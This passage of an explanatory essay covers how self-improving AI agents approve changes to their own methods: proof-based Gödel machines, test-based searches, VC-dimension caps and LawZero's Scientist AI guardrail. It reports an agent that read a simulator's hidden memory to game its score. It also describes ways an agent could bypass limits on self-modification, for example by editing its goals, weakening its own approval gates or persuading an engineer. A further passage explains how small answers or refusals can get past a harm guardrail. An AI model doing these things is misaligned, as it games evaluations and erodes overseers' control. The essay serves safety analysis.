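Every agent that improved also got longer, but more added length did not reliably mean more improvement. On company filings, RoboPhD's agent was four times as long as Autoresearch's but only 2.2 points better. On cloud scheduling, the shortest of the three evolved agents was the best. On ARC-AGI, the longest agent was clearly the best, but an overseer checking how it reached its answers would have to read 46 times as much code as in the starting agent.

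Thirty-seven statements in that code print what the agent is doing, which makes it easier to follow. After the search had spent three rounds building agents that put candidate answers to a vote, Claude concluded in round 21 that voting was spoiling good answers and went back to a simpler design. Still, the programs generally grew longer. An earlier paper on the same system, also titled *RoboPhD* (2026), describes an agent for database queries that grew from about 70 lines of code and instructions to more than 1,500 in 18 rounds.

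Such a search can also find methods that nobody wants. The cloud scheduling task was to finish a computing job on time using cheap machines that might become unavailable at any moment. During development, Autoresearch produced an agent that read the machines' future availability from the simulator's memory. It cut the cost to $85.4, lower than any agent achieved without exploiting the simulator. The agent would have won on score alone, but Borthwick and colleagues noticed the loophole and closed it.

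### Better reasoning or more resources

The starting agent for ARC-AGI made one request to the model and gave one answer per puzzle. The evolved agents could make up to ten requests and give two answers, with credit if either was right. If an agent is right 27.8% of the time and its errors are independent, a second answer alone would raise its score to 48%. The real effect is surely smaller, because an agent that gets a puzzle wrong once will often get it wrong again. Borthwick and colleagues didn't compare the evolved agents with a simple one that used its full allowance, so we can't tell how many of the 38 points came from the extra attempts.

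Some of the gain probably came from better inference. The evolved agent has the model write a program that expresses a possible rule, runs the program on the example grids, and prioritises programs that reproduce all of them. If no program passes, it uses direct guesses. A Bayesian would recognise writing and testing programs as proposing hypotheses and rejecting those that contradict the evidence.

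In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the gains came mostly from tools. At first the agent could change a file only by overwriting it, but it soon wrote an editor that could alter a few lines. In round 9 it built a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. When Robeyns and colleagues ran the same process on hard questions in mathematics and science, where such tools are of little use, they saw little improvement. The whole agent averaged 76%, while o3-mini on its own, at a high effort setting, averaged 83%. The agent often passed the question straight to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning aids it had invented interfered with a model that could already reason.

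An agent can also change its method of reasoning. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how Gödel Agent, an earlier self-editing system, handled the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. It began by having a language model work on each puzzle, then switched to a search program without being told to, and got every puzzle right. There are at most 7,680 ways to order four numbers, choose three operations and place the brackets, so a computer can try them all almost instantly. A fixed outer rule for choosing among methods would have allowed this switch only if its designers had included search among the options.

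The paper-reviewing hyperagents are a less clear-cut case. Early versions told the model to adopt a "rigorous" persona, while later ones had it work through a checklist in stages and applied explicit rules for accepting or rejecting. The later versions use the same model but a different procedure for reaching a verdict from the evidence, although the extra stages may also use more computing time.

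### Teaching a model a known rule

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an experiment that tested little besides inference. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had language models recommend flights to simulated customers. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, recommended one, and then learned which one the customer preferred. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers.

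There were 624 possible customers, each with different preferences, so a program could do the Bayesian calculation exactly. It started by giving each customer equal probability, and was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

Most of the language models learned little from the customer's choices. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored 37% after both the first and fifth rounds. The best of the eight models, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds instead of five meaningfully improved their results. Human volunteers, who dealt with 48 of the customers, went from 39% to 47%.

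Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models further in two ways. Some copies learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the customer's preferred flight. Others learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its many mistakes. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

| Model | No further training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
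| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian program's guesses, which could be wrong, than from the oracle's correct answers, probably because the oracle relies on information that the model can't have. Suppose a customer's first choice is both the cheapest flight and the earliest. In the next round, the oracle picks an expensive early flight because it has access to the customer's preferences, and this customer cares only about time. Nothing the model has seen supports that pick over a cheap late flight, so the model can learn little from it. The Bayesian program's guesses depend only on evidence that the model has also seen.

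The trained models had no new tools or extra rounds of evidence, so the improvement came from how they used the customer's choices. Their recommendations matched the Bayesian program's about 80% of the time. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) stress that the skill also carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping for real products online. The shopping result is more impressive because an exact Bayesian model of real products would be very difficult to write.

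However, the flight task was ideal for Bayes's rule. The hypothesis class contained every customer, the prior matched how often each one appeared, and the exact calculation took little compute. No discovered procedure could have beaten the Bayesian program on average under those conditions, but few real problems meet them. The language models were also weak by current standards. Filbry and colleagues' results on Twenty Questions suggest that newer models gain less from a scheme that designers impose.

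The experiment also didn't strictly fix the models' inference procedure. Each network learned some way to imitate the Bayesian program, and its answers still differ from the program's about one time in five.

Ordinary training can also produce something close to Bayesian updating without a Bayesian teacher. *Everything Is Prediction* reviews evidence that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, come close to the best possible Bayesian predictions on a range of test problems. But language models in actual use only partly pass checks for Bayesian consistency. For example, their predictions can change when the same examples appear in a different order, a fault Jeffrey found in his own rule. Bayes's rule can therefore help designers find faults in a discovered procedure, even if the agent never runs the rule.

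## How a change of procedure is approved

The approval rule determines when an agent adopts a discovered procedure. Rules range from rejecting every change, which keeps the agent's procedure fixed, to accepting every change, which leaves the agent free. In between, designers can require a proof that the change will help, a good enough test score, or a good score from a method under a complexity limit.

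### Why an agent would want another method

An agent can want a new method whenever better beliefs would serve its goal, even if it has no drive to improve itself. Suppose the pump inspector's goal is to save its factory money. It has 10,000 verdicts left to give, and each wrong one costs $100. It expects to get 5% of them wrong with its present method and 4% wrong with a neural network that it could train for $2,000. It therefore expects switching to prevent 100 mistakes and save $8,000 after the cost of training.

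Speed can also be a reason to change a procedure. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers model an agent and an environment that run on the same clock, so the environment keeps running while the agent thinks. They distinguish adaptation, finding a better action for the same situation, from self-improvement, finding the same action more quickly. An inspector satisfied with the accuracy of Bayes's rule would still have reason to adopt a faster algorithm if pumps arrived faster than it could judge them.

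*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models an agent whose action at each step includes both what to do in the world and which policy to follow at the next step. A policy is a complete rule for turning everything the agent has seen into an action. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a change of policy, because a policy such as "update by Bayes's rule, then take the best action" already covers any evidence that might arrive.

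In this model, an agent can change its future policy in any way by changing its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes. The inspector could therefore get around a ban on changing its reasoning if it could still edit its goals. If it gave itself the goal of agreeing with the neural network, it would follow the network's method in practice while still reasoning by Bayes's rule.

The inspector could also get the network's verdicts without editing itself, by sending its readings to an outside program, training a successor or persuading an engineer to install the network. A ban on all of these routes would also block some useful work, because an inspector that can't use any new program can't use the software for a better sensor. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) handles these routes by assuming the worst case, an agent with unlimited ability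 to change itself. Worst-case results for that agent also hold for agents with less freedom.

### Approval by proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which has a very strict approval rule. The machine starts with a program for its task, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. As Wang, Dorchen and Jin summarise the design, the axioms and other starting information cover the machine's hardware, its starting software, its environment and its utility function. The machine then works as follows:

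1. While the machine does its task, the proof searcher runs many small programs that generate proofs.
2. The searcher considers a possible rewrite of the machine's code.
3. It looks for a proof that making this rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
4. If it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

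Under step 3, a rewrite must be better than waiting for an alternative, not just better than the current procedure. Suppose the inspector has 1,000 pumps left and takes 10 seconds over each, for a total of 10,000 seconds. A rewrite that takes 1,200 seconds to install would cut the time per pump to 4 seconds and the total to 5,200. Suppose the axioms also imply that, after another 100 pumps, the searcher will find a method that takes 1 second per pump and 1,200 seconds to install. Waiting and installing only that method would take 3,100 seconds in total, while installing both would take 3,700. The machine should therefore reject the first rewrite, even though it would nearly halve the remaining time. Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine approves is better, by its own utility function, than waiting for an alternative.

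The searcher divides its time among the proof-generating programs according to weights that the designer sets in advance. A program with a weight of 1/1,000 gets a thousandth of the time, so it takes about a thousand times as long to find its proof as it would if it ran alone. In Schmidhuber's theorem about the speed of the search, this factor is a constant, but in practice it could easily turn a one-hour search into a six-week one.

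Proof is a good test for a change that leaves the answers the same. A few lines of algebra show that multiplying odds gives the same posterior as the usual form of Bayes's rule, and counting the operations shows which is quicker. The neural network is much harder to approve, because its error rate depends on pumps that haven't arrived yet. A proof would need axioms about those pumps, and if the axioms were wrong, a valid proof could lead to the approval of a harmful change. Requiring proof would therefore come close to banning most changes in how an agent weighs evidence.

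### Trusting a successor

The proof rule has a further difficulty when an agent hands over to another agent that also relies on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines a tiling agent as one that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

Suppose the inspector takes an action only if its proof system, T, proves that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The inspector can prove that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that those actions will be safe, it also needs a proof in T that whatever T proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem (1955) rules out such a proof, because T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for claims P that T can already prove.

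To see why, suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P".

1. Construct a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then P". Standard methods for building self-referring sentences make this possible.
2. T can now reason about the case in which T proves S. In that case T also proves that it proves S, and combining this with S gives a proof of P. So if T proves S, T proves P.
3. By the starting assumption, if T proves P, then P. So if T proves S, then P. This is what S means, so T has proved S.
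4. T can verify that it has proved S, and S then gives P. So T proves P.

If T could prove that all its theorems were true, we could let P be "0 = 1", and T would prove that too. The inspector can still approve a particular action of its successor by proving in advance that the action is safe. But a successor is meant to handle cases the inspector hasn't worked out.

One remedy is to give the inspector a stronger system, T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true. The inspector can then approve a successor that uses plain T. However, that successor can't approve another agent that uses the same system, so each generation has to use a weaker system than the one before. If the designer stacks 100 such axioms, the chain reaches plain T after 100 handovers.

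Designers could instead keep one proof checker outside the agents and have it examine each proposed action separately. No agent would then have to prove that its own proof system is trustworthy, but people would have to trust the checker, and the agents could never adopt a better logic.

Other remedies replace proof with something weaker. A logical inductor learns from experience to trust its later beliefs, but this doesn't by itself show that a successor will choose good actions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a research note, relaxes an assumption that an agent knows exactly which choice its later self will find best. If the agent's error about that choice is worth at most ε, no self-modification looks more than ε better than carrying on. The note doesn't guarantee that the agent will tile. For that, the error must shrink to zero as the agent learns, and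 the limit must hold for every self-modification at once, because different modifications lead to different observations.

### Approval by test

People can approve a method by testing it, even if nobody can prove anything about it or explain it. Zimmermann and colleagues propose searching a whole family of agents for the one with the smallest worst-case loss, where loss is the gap between an agent's score in an environment and the best score any agent achieves there. Suppose one inspector scores 10 in the first factory and 2 in the second, another scores 3 and 9, and a third scores 7 and 6. The first two inspectors each have a worst-case loss of 7, while the third's is 3, so the search selects the third, whether or not it uses probabilities. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that "we lose transparency, but we gain access to the whole agent space."

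A test score can also be misleading for agents that edit their own code, because a version that does well on today's tasks may be poor at producing better versions. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) therefore judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. They define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the expected score of the agent that the search would choose from that clade when the search budget runs out.

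A system that knew the expected final score of each agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants) exactly could provably make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under four assumptions. These are that only the final agent's score matters, tests can be repeated under the same conditions, finding proofs uses none of the budget, and each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it. The machine compares a parent with its new child, keeps one to modify next, and can never go back to the other. Its final agent must then come from the clade of the one it kept, so that clade's expected final score is the exact value of keeping that agent. The machine therefore only has to compare the scores of the two clades.

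No real system has access to these values, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates them by pooling the test results of every agent in the clade. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests, and its two descendants pass 9 of 20 each. Agent B passes 8 of 20, and its two descendants pass 13 and 15. A's clade has passed 50% of its tests and B's has passed 60%, so the system would usually modify B next, even though A itself scored higher. The system makes this choice by randomly drawing a plausible success rate for each clade and picking the agent whose clade has the highest draw. It also limits how quickly it creates agents, to avoid spreading its tests too thinly. It will have about 16 agents after 100 evaluations and about 55 after 800.

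Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested how well the measure each system uses to guide its next modification predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. On 60 software tasks, the pooled estimate correlated at 0.78 with that score, against 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent's measure and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results, and without that weighting the lead was much smaller, at 0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41. On another set of coding tasks, the pooled estimate was clearly the better predictor with or without the weighting. With the pooled estimate, the final agent solved only two more of the 60 tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, though the search used less than half the computing time.

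The theorem supports the working system less than the name suggests. The pooled estimate averages results from agents the system has already tested, while the quantity in the theorem depends on how the search continues. One agent also rewrote itself to make several rounds of changes in a single step without being told to, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that each modification uses a fixed amount of resources. And if only the final score counts, the system can approve a change that makes the agent harder to understand or correct, as long as the score doesn't fall.

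### When the test has nothing more to teach

An agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it", as Alex Iacob, a doctoral student, told the University of Cambridge, and for some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, there is no standard test to begin with. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator improve along with the agents. The search runs in stages:

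1. One evaluator, such as an AI paper reviewer, stays frozen for the whole stage and grades every agent that needs it.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and scores them on examples with trusted answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the stage, the best rival replaces the current evaluator if it has a higher score on those examples. In a tie, the current evaluator stays.
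4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and grades old agents again when it needs them.

The score in step 3 is a cautious estimate of the evaluator's success rate, with a 5% chance that the true rate is lower. A rival that has judged five out of five papers correctly scores about 61%, while one that has judged 45 out of 50 correctly scores about 80%, so a short lucky run isn't enough. If each estimate may be off by 3 percentage points, though, the new evaluator could still be up to 6 points worse than the old one.

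Deleting old scores when the evaluator is replaced prevents unfair comparisons. If a lenient reviewer accepted 14 of one writer's 20 papers, and a strict one accepted 8 of another writer's 20, we can't tell from those numbers who writes better. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed after they replaced the evaluator. The amount of re-grading stays manageable because replacements become less frequent. If the evaluator is replaced each time the total number of evaluations doubles, a search with 1,000 evaluations needs at most 2,000 re-gradings, whereas re-grading everything after each evaluation would need about 500,000.

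Iacob and colleagues compared this system with a version of the Huxley-Gödel search with a fixed evaluator. On a software benchmark that already had reliable tests, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the success rate on unseen tasks from 75.0% to 82.1%. In paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the new system's papers and 21.8% of the other's, after searches of similar cost. In proof writing, the new system's general-purpose agent scored 3.73 out of 7, the same as the other system's. Its best specialist scored 4.33 after a longer search, but with standard errors of about 0.4, that lead could be due to chance.

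The paper-writing result also depends on the reviewer. One reviewer on the panel accepted 1% of the rival's papers and 2% of the new system's, while another accepted 12% and 43%, and no human reviewed any of them. The trusted examples measure how well a reviewer judges human-written papers, so they may not reveal a trick that only AI writers use. The team did find a fault of this kind in the reviewer from the fixed search, which accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. To correct it, they collected the AI papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, although the more lenient reviewer agreed more often.

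Even in this system, the labelled examples and the code that runs the search stay fixed. The limit on improvement is now the human labels used to judge the evaluator, rather than the evaluator itself. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may limit how good an evaluator can get, which is one reason they added the collection of wrongly accepted papers.

### Approval under a cap

A change can also pass a fair test and still damage the agent's ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin analyse this risk by dividing a learner into five parts that it might change.

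| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Training for longer | The learner can fit accidents in its data |
| Representation | Allowing more complicated rules | The set of possible rules grows |
| Architecture | Making a network wider or deeper | The set of possible rules usually grows |
| Substrate | Moving to another computer | No loss if the computers are equally general, but too little memory can prevent learning |
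| Metacognition | Choosing changes in a new way | Different changes to the other parts get through |

Their polynomial learner, which sorts numbers into two groups by the sign of a curve, illustrates the risk. Suppose it has to learn that pumps with a vibration reading above 50 need repair, on a scale from 0 to 100. It has 20 evenly spaced readings, and two of the labels are wrong, one well inside each half of the scale. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign once, and if it does so at 50, it matches 18 of the 20 labels. Matching each wrong label takes two more sign changes, for a total of five, so a polynomial of degree 5 can match all 20.

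An approval rule based only on fit to these readings will accept each increase in degree. But the new curve is wrong in a strip around each bad label, and together the strips cover about 10% of the scale. The table shows how often each learner's verdicts would match the labels of new pumps if 10% of those labels were also wrong.

| Learner | With 20 readings | With 2,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | 90% | 90% |
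| Degree capped at 3 | 86% | About 90% |
| No cap | 82% | About 82% |

With the degree capped at 3, the curve has two sign changes to spare, enough to match one isolated bad label. That does some harm with 20 readings, but with 2,000 the strip around the label is tiny. Without a cap, the learner raises the degree into the hundreds to match about 200 bad labels. Roughly a tenth of the scale is still closest to a bad label, so a hundred times as much data has not helped.

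The general result uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of rules is. This dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Polynomials of degree 1 can label two points in all four ways, but they can't label three points in a row as sound, faulty, sound. Their VC dimension is therefore 2, and for degree k it is k + 1.

A learner that can change itself may lose the guarantee that an amount of data known in advance will probably be enough to bring it close to the best available rule, whatever the source of the data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that it keeps this guarantee exactly when a single finite limit holds for the VC dimension of every set of rules it could reach by changing itself. With such a limit, the gap between measured and true error shrinks for all reachable rules together as data accumulate. Without one, for any amount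 of data, the learner could reach a set of rules that needs more.

The limit has to apply to the combined set of all rules the agent can reach. An agent that works with only one rule at a time uses a set with a VC dimension of zero at every step, but it can still fit anything if it can switch to any other rule after seeing the data.

### The Two-Gate rule

The theorem leads to a simple approval rule, which Wang, Dorchen and Jin call Two-Gate. It accepts a change only if both of these conditions hold:

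- The new method's error on a separate validation set is lower by at least 2ε + τ.
- The new method belongs to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K.

Here τ is the real improvement the designer demands, and ε allows for luck in the validation set. With n validation examples and a probability δ that the allowance fails:

ε = c × √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

In their experiment, Wang, Dorchen and Jin used 60 validation examples, K = 31, δ = 0.05 and c = 0.1, where c is a constant from the theory. These values make ε about 7.5 percentage points. With τ at 1 point, a method with a measured error of 30% could be replaced only by one with a measured error of 14% or less. If both measured errors are within ε of the true errors, the old method's true error is at least 22.5% and the new one's is at most 21.5%, so the change is a real improvement of at least one point.

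This caution can block useful changes. If an agent found 50 small repairs that each reduced the error by 0.3 points, Two-Gate would reject each one individually, although together they would reduce it by 15 points. More validation data lowers the allowance, to 0.75 points with 6,000 examples. But the choice of c matters just as much. With c = 1 and 60 examples, ε would be 75 points and no change could pass, so the experiment's smaller constant made the rule usable.

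The rule also limits how many changes an agent can make. If the error starts at 30% and the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, the agent can make at most 20 accepted changes that each lower the error by one percentage point. It can use the same validation set for all of them if the designer chose the family, the cap and the thresholds before looking at that set. The final guarantee is relative to the best rule in the set where the learner stops, which may not be the best in the whole family.

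Wang, Dorchen and Jin tried the rule on artificial data. A learner with 150 training examples could raise the degree of its polynomial as far as 30. Its error on new data was 35.0% under Two-Gate and 40.9% under a rule that accepted any extra complexity that didn't worsen the fit to the training data. They had flipped 35% of the labels at random, so the Two-Gate learner did about as well as any rule could. However, the comparison doesn't show that the cap was responsible, because the other rule had neither a cap nor a validation test. The cap may never have blocked anything, because it was set at 31, the VC dimension of one-variable polynomials of degree 30, the highest degree allowed.

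In a second experiment, the set of rules stayed the same and the only change the learner could make was to train longer. One version stopped when its steps added up to a fixed total, and the other continued for 50,000 steps. The version that stopped early had a much smaller gap between its error on new data and on the training data. A small gap doesn't guarantee a good result, though, because a learner that has barely started training does equally badly on both kinds of data.

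### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the data come independently from one source that never changes. An agent often breaks this assumption because its actions affect the data it sees next. The source can also change for other reasons. If the factory starts buying pumps from another supplier, the old validation set no longer represents the factory's pumps, and Two-Gate could approve a harmful change with high confidence. The theorem also accounts for the number of examples but not computing time, and the main analysis covers changes to one part of the learner at a time.

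The boundary is less practical than it sounds because the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible source of data. Large neural networks often generalise well despite being far more flexible than the theory would allow for their data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin reply that one oversized model may do well, but risk builds up when an agent enlarges itself hundreds of times. That is plausible, but the theorem shows only that the guarantee is lost, not that the agent will fail on the data it actually meets. Their strongest result about agents ruining themselves also assumes a utility function that directly rewards extra complexity, which few designers would choose.

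Flexibility is also hard to measure. For agents built from language models and code, Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest counting parameters, documents in a database or functions in a library. These counts are easy to make but can miss a great deal. For example, one line of code that calls a stronger language model barely enlarges the library but may greatly increase what the agent can do. The cap would have to cover the agent and its tools together, and nobody yet has a good way to measure the combination.

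Neither gate checks whether people can still correct the agent. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes agents becoming resistant to feedback, which a test of prediction error alone wouldn't detect.

Finally, the agent might change the gates, since approval is part of its metacognition, one of the five parts it can modify. If it raises K or replaces the validation set, every later change goes through a weaker test. Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore guarantee the result only if the agent can't edit the gates at all, or if every edit to them keeps all future methods inside the same capped family. The second option gives the agent more freedom, but it requires a check on those edits that the agent can't weaken.

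## Fixing the answer sought but not the method

Two-Gate and the other approval rules check each new method before an agent adopts it. Designers can also leave the method open and fix only the answer it should approximate, roughly as in Gemini's protein calculation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the most ambitious design of this kind, the Scientist AI, as a safer alternative to AI agents. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to build it.

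Bengio worries that AI systems could acquire goals that nobody chose. Language models first learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then developers reward them for answers that users like. The core of the Scientist AI is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and outputs the probability that the statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the Predictor without giving it goals.

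### Sorting facts from claims

The Predictor would learn from much the same text as today's language models, but software would first rewrite each item as a statement that is certainly true. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems would stay in factual form. Everything else would become a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time. If a website states that the Earth is flat, the dataset would record only that the website stated it. This treats a whole dataset the way the Bayesian reply to Jeffrey's doubts treats uncertain evidence.

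Outside science, almost all the records would be communication acts, so the Predictor would get little training on facts. The design therefore requires that when a record shows someone asserting X, the possible explanations include "X is true", and the Predictor must give that explanation a probability.

Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be the better explanation in most cases, because a single fact, such as a drug's effectiveness, can explain what many unconnected people wrote about it. They present this as an assumption to test. The assumption looks weakest when sources copy each other. If every textbook repeats the same mistake, "the claim is true" explains the textbooks about as well as "the authors copied one another".

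### Training towards a posterior

The target for each query is the posterior probability of the statement given its context and the whole dataset. This posterior depends on a prior over causal models, which are computer programs that describe how some facts bring about others. Shorter programs might get more prior weight, as in Solomonoff induction. The training objective must be zero when all the Predictor's answers equal the posterior, and positive otherwise. Training the Predictor this way is amortised inference on a very large scale.

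The Predictor can answer directly, or it can use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to those statements and combines them. The aim is to avoid confident errors. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails if it answers above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it will typically receive, such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues.

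That is a large assumption, because even approximate Bayesian inference is intractable in the worst case. The proposed remedy is to leave a safety margin and abstain when the likely error is large. Even then, the guarantee covers only typical queries, and someone trying to fool the Predictor will look for unusual ones.

### Keeping consequences out of training

An accurate forecaster can still have a reason to interfere with the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to forecast the World Cup correctly. The player could predict that Brazil will lose, and then play badly.

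Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. The training program may compare the Predictor's answers with a fixed dataset, but it may not reward or select a version because of what its answers would cause. This rules out reinforcement learning from users' reactions and choosing between trained versions by how well they performed after release. Later events can be included in a larger dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. The rule also applies to people's choices, so a company that kept whichever version its customers preferred would be selecting for consequences, even if its training code did not.

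Formally, the rule is a symmetry. Suppose a marker on a number line moves one step at a time, and its probability of moving right is whatever the Predictor announces, between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is then correct, so accuracy alone can't prevent steering. The Predictor could keep the marker near +5 by announcing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

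The prior does not distinguish left from right, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them alike. If it announces 75% at −3, it must announce 25% at +3. Steering towards +5 would require 75% in both places, so the symmetry forbids it. However, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a predictor that steers the marker towards zero passes the test, because swapping left and right does not change its behaviour. They require the symmetry only of the training process, since a partly trained network will make lopsided errors.

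### One query through the guardrail

The Predictor can still forecast the effects of an answer when another program queries it, and the guardrail relies on this. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the probability at 55%. It might reach that figure using a statement generated by the Explainer, such as "the second step destroys the toxin". If the Predictor assigns a 40% probability to that statement, and estimates that the steps have a 10% chance of working if the statement is true and 85% if it is false, the total is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 85% = 55%.

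Before releasing this number, the surrounding code has the Predictor estimate the chance of serious harm in two cases, one where the user gets the answer and one where the user gets none. In LawZero's example the first figure is 30%. LawZero gives no second figure, so suppose it is 1%. The guardrail compares the two in log-odds:

added risk = ln(0.30 / 0.70) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) = 3.75

With a threshold of, say, 0.1, the user gets no prediction. The guardrail compares the threshold only with the risk of harm that the answer adds, so if the chance of harm without the answer had been 29%, the added risk would have been 0.05 and the guardrail would have released the answer.

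Small additions can accumulate. A hundred answers that each add 0.09 would all pass, but if their effects add up, they would raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 0.8%. Refusals can also reveal information. A user who submits 100 recipes and gets low probabilities for 95 of them has learned which five to try.

### The safety theorem

On 2 July 2026 LawZero released a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. The theorem groups networks into bands with similar scores on the training objective, and it uses two quantities:

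- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random.
- C is the most that training multiplies the dangerous share within any band.

At every step of training, the result is:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one random network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the chance that the trained network is dangerous is at most one in a million. This follows because the dangerous share in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. It is harder to show that C × R is small and that a small value would mean the system is safe, which takes several assumptions.

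| Assumption | Reason given for it |
|---|---|
| The harm requires many coordinated wrong answers | The theorem isn't meant for harm from a single mistake |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band at the start | Few patterns of error would support any one harmful plan |
| Training does not make them much more common | No training signal depends on consequences |
| The exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | None in general, so designers must check this for each use |
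| The prior and data are neutral | The prior is broad, and nobody selected the data to steer the result |

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, illustrates the case for rarity with a player who needs 100 good moves to win a game of Go, where only 1% of the available moves are good each time. Random play would succeed with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For 100 users to be seriously harmed, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

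They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors may be far from independent, because a single fault could cause all of them. A predictor that had learned chemistry, but not yet how its answers affect people, would estimate the same harm whether it answered or not. The guardrail would then release everything. If one network in 1,000 had that fault, R would be at least 1/1,000 in some band, provided the released answers were harmful enough. Training must give some minimum weight to questions about harm, which should help correct the fault but doesn't make the fault rare. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where networks can vary without changing their scores much.

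The assumption about training matters even more. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them because the objective rewards accuracy. The rarity of dangerous networks therefore protects people only if training doesn't favour them too. Consequence-invariance removes the most obvious reason it would, but C could still be large by accident, for example if the training algorithm reached dangerous networks more easily than harmless ones with the same score.

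Neither quantity is easy to measure. A random network almost never scores as well as a trained one, so researchers can't sample the bands that matter by drawing networks at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching those bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the assumption that they are rare, but finding none would not confirm it. Bengio and colleagues also offer a fallback argument that doesn't use C or R. With unlimited training, the Predictor would reach the posterior, and the system would then be safe if the posterior is, but real training always stops before that point.

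### What exists so far

The theory is well ahead of the engineering. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the software that sorts facts from claims, but they give no finished algorithm and report no experiments. The experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page instead tests whether existing language models can detect that someone has disturbed their internal activity.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio agreed that the plan is to start with a rough version. He said the mathematics probably won't apply to it because it won't meet all the conditions. One likely gap is the starting point, since the full design starts from a random network and a cheap prototype might start from an existing language model. Bengio still expects the rough version to be a useful guardrail for other companies' agents.

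Funding is no longer the main obstacle. According to a LawZero (2026) announcement, Canada and Germany have committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Be Giant's November 2026 magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### A method that nobody wrote

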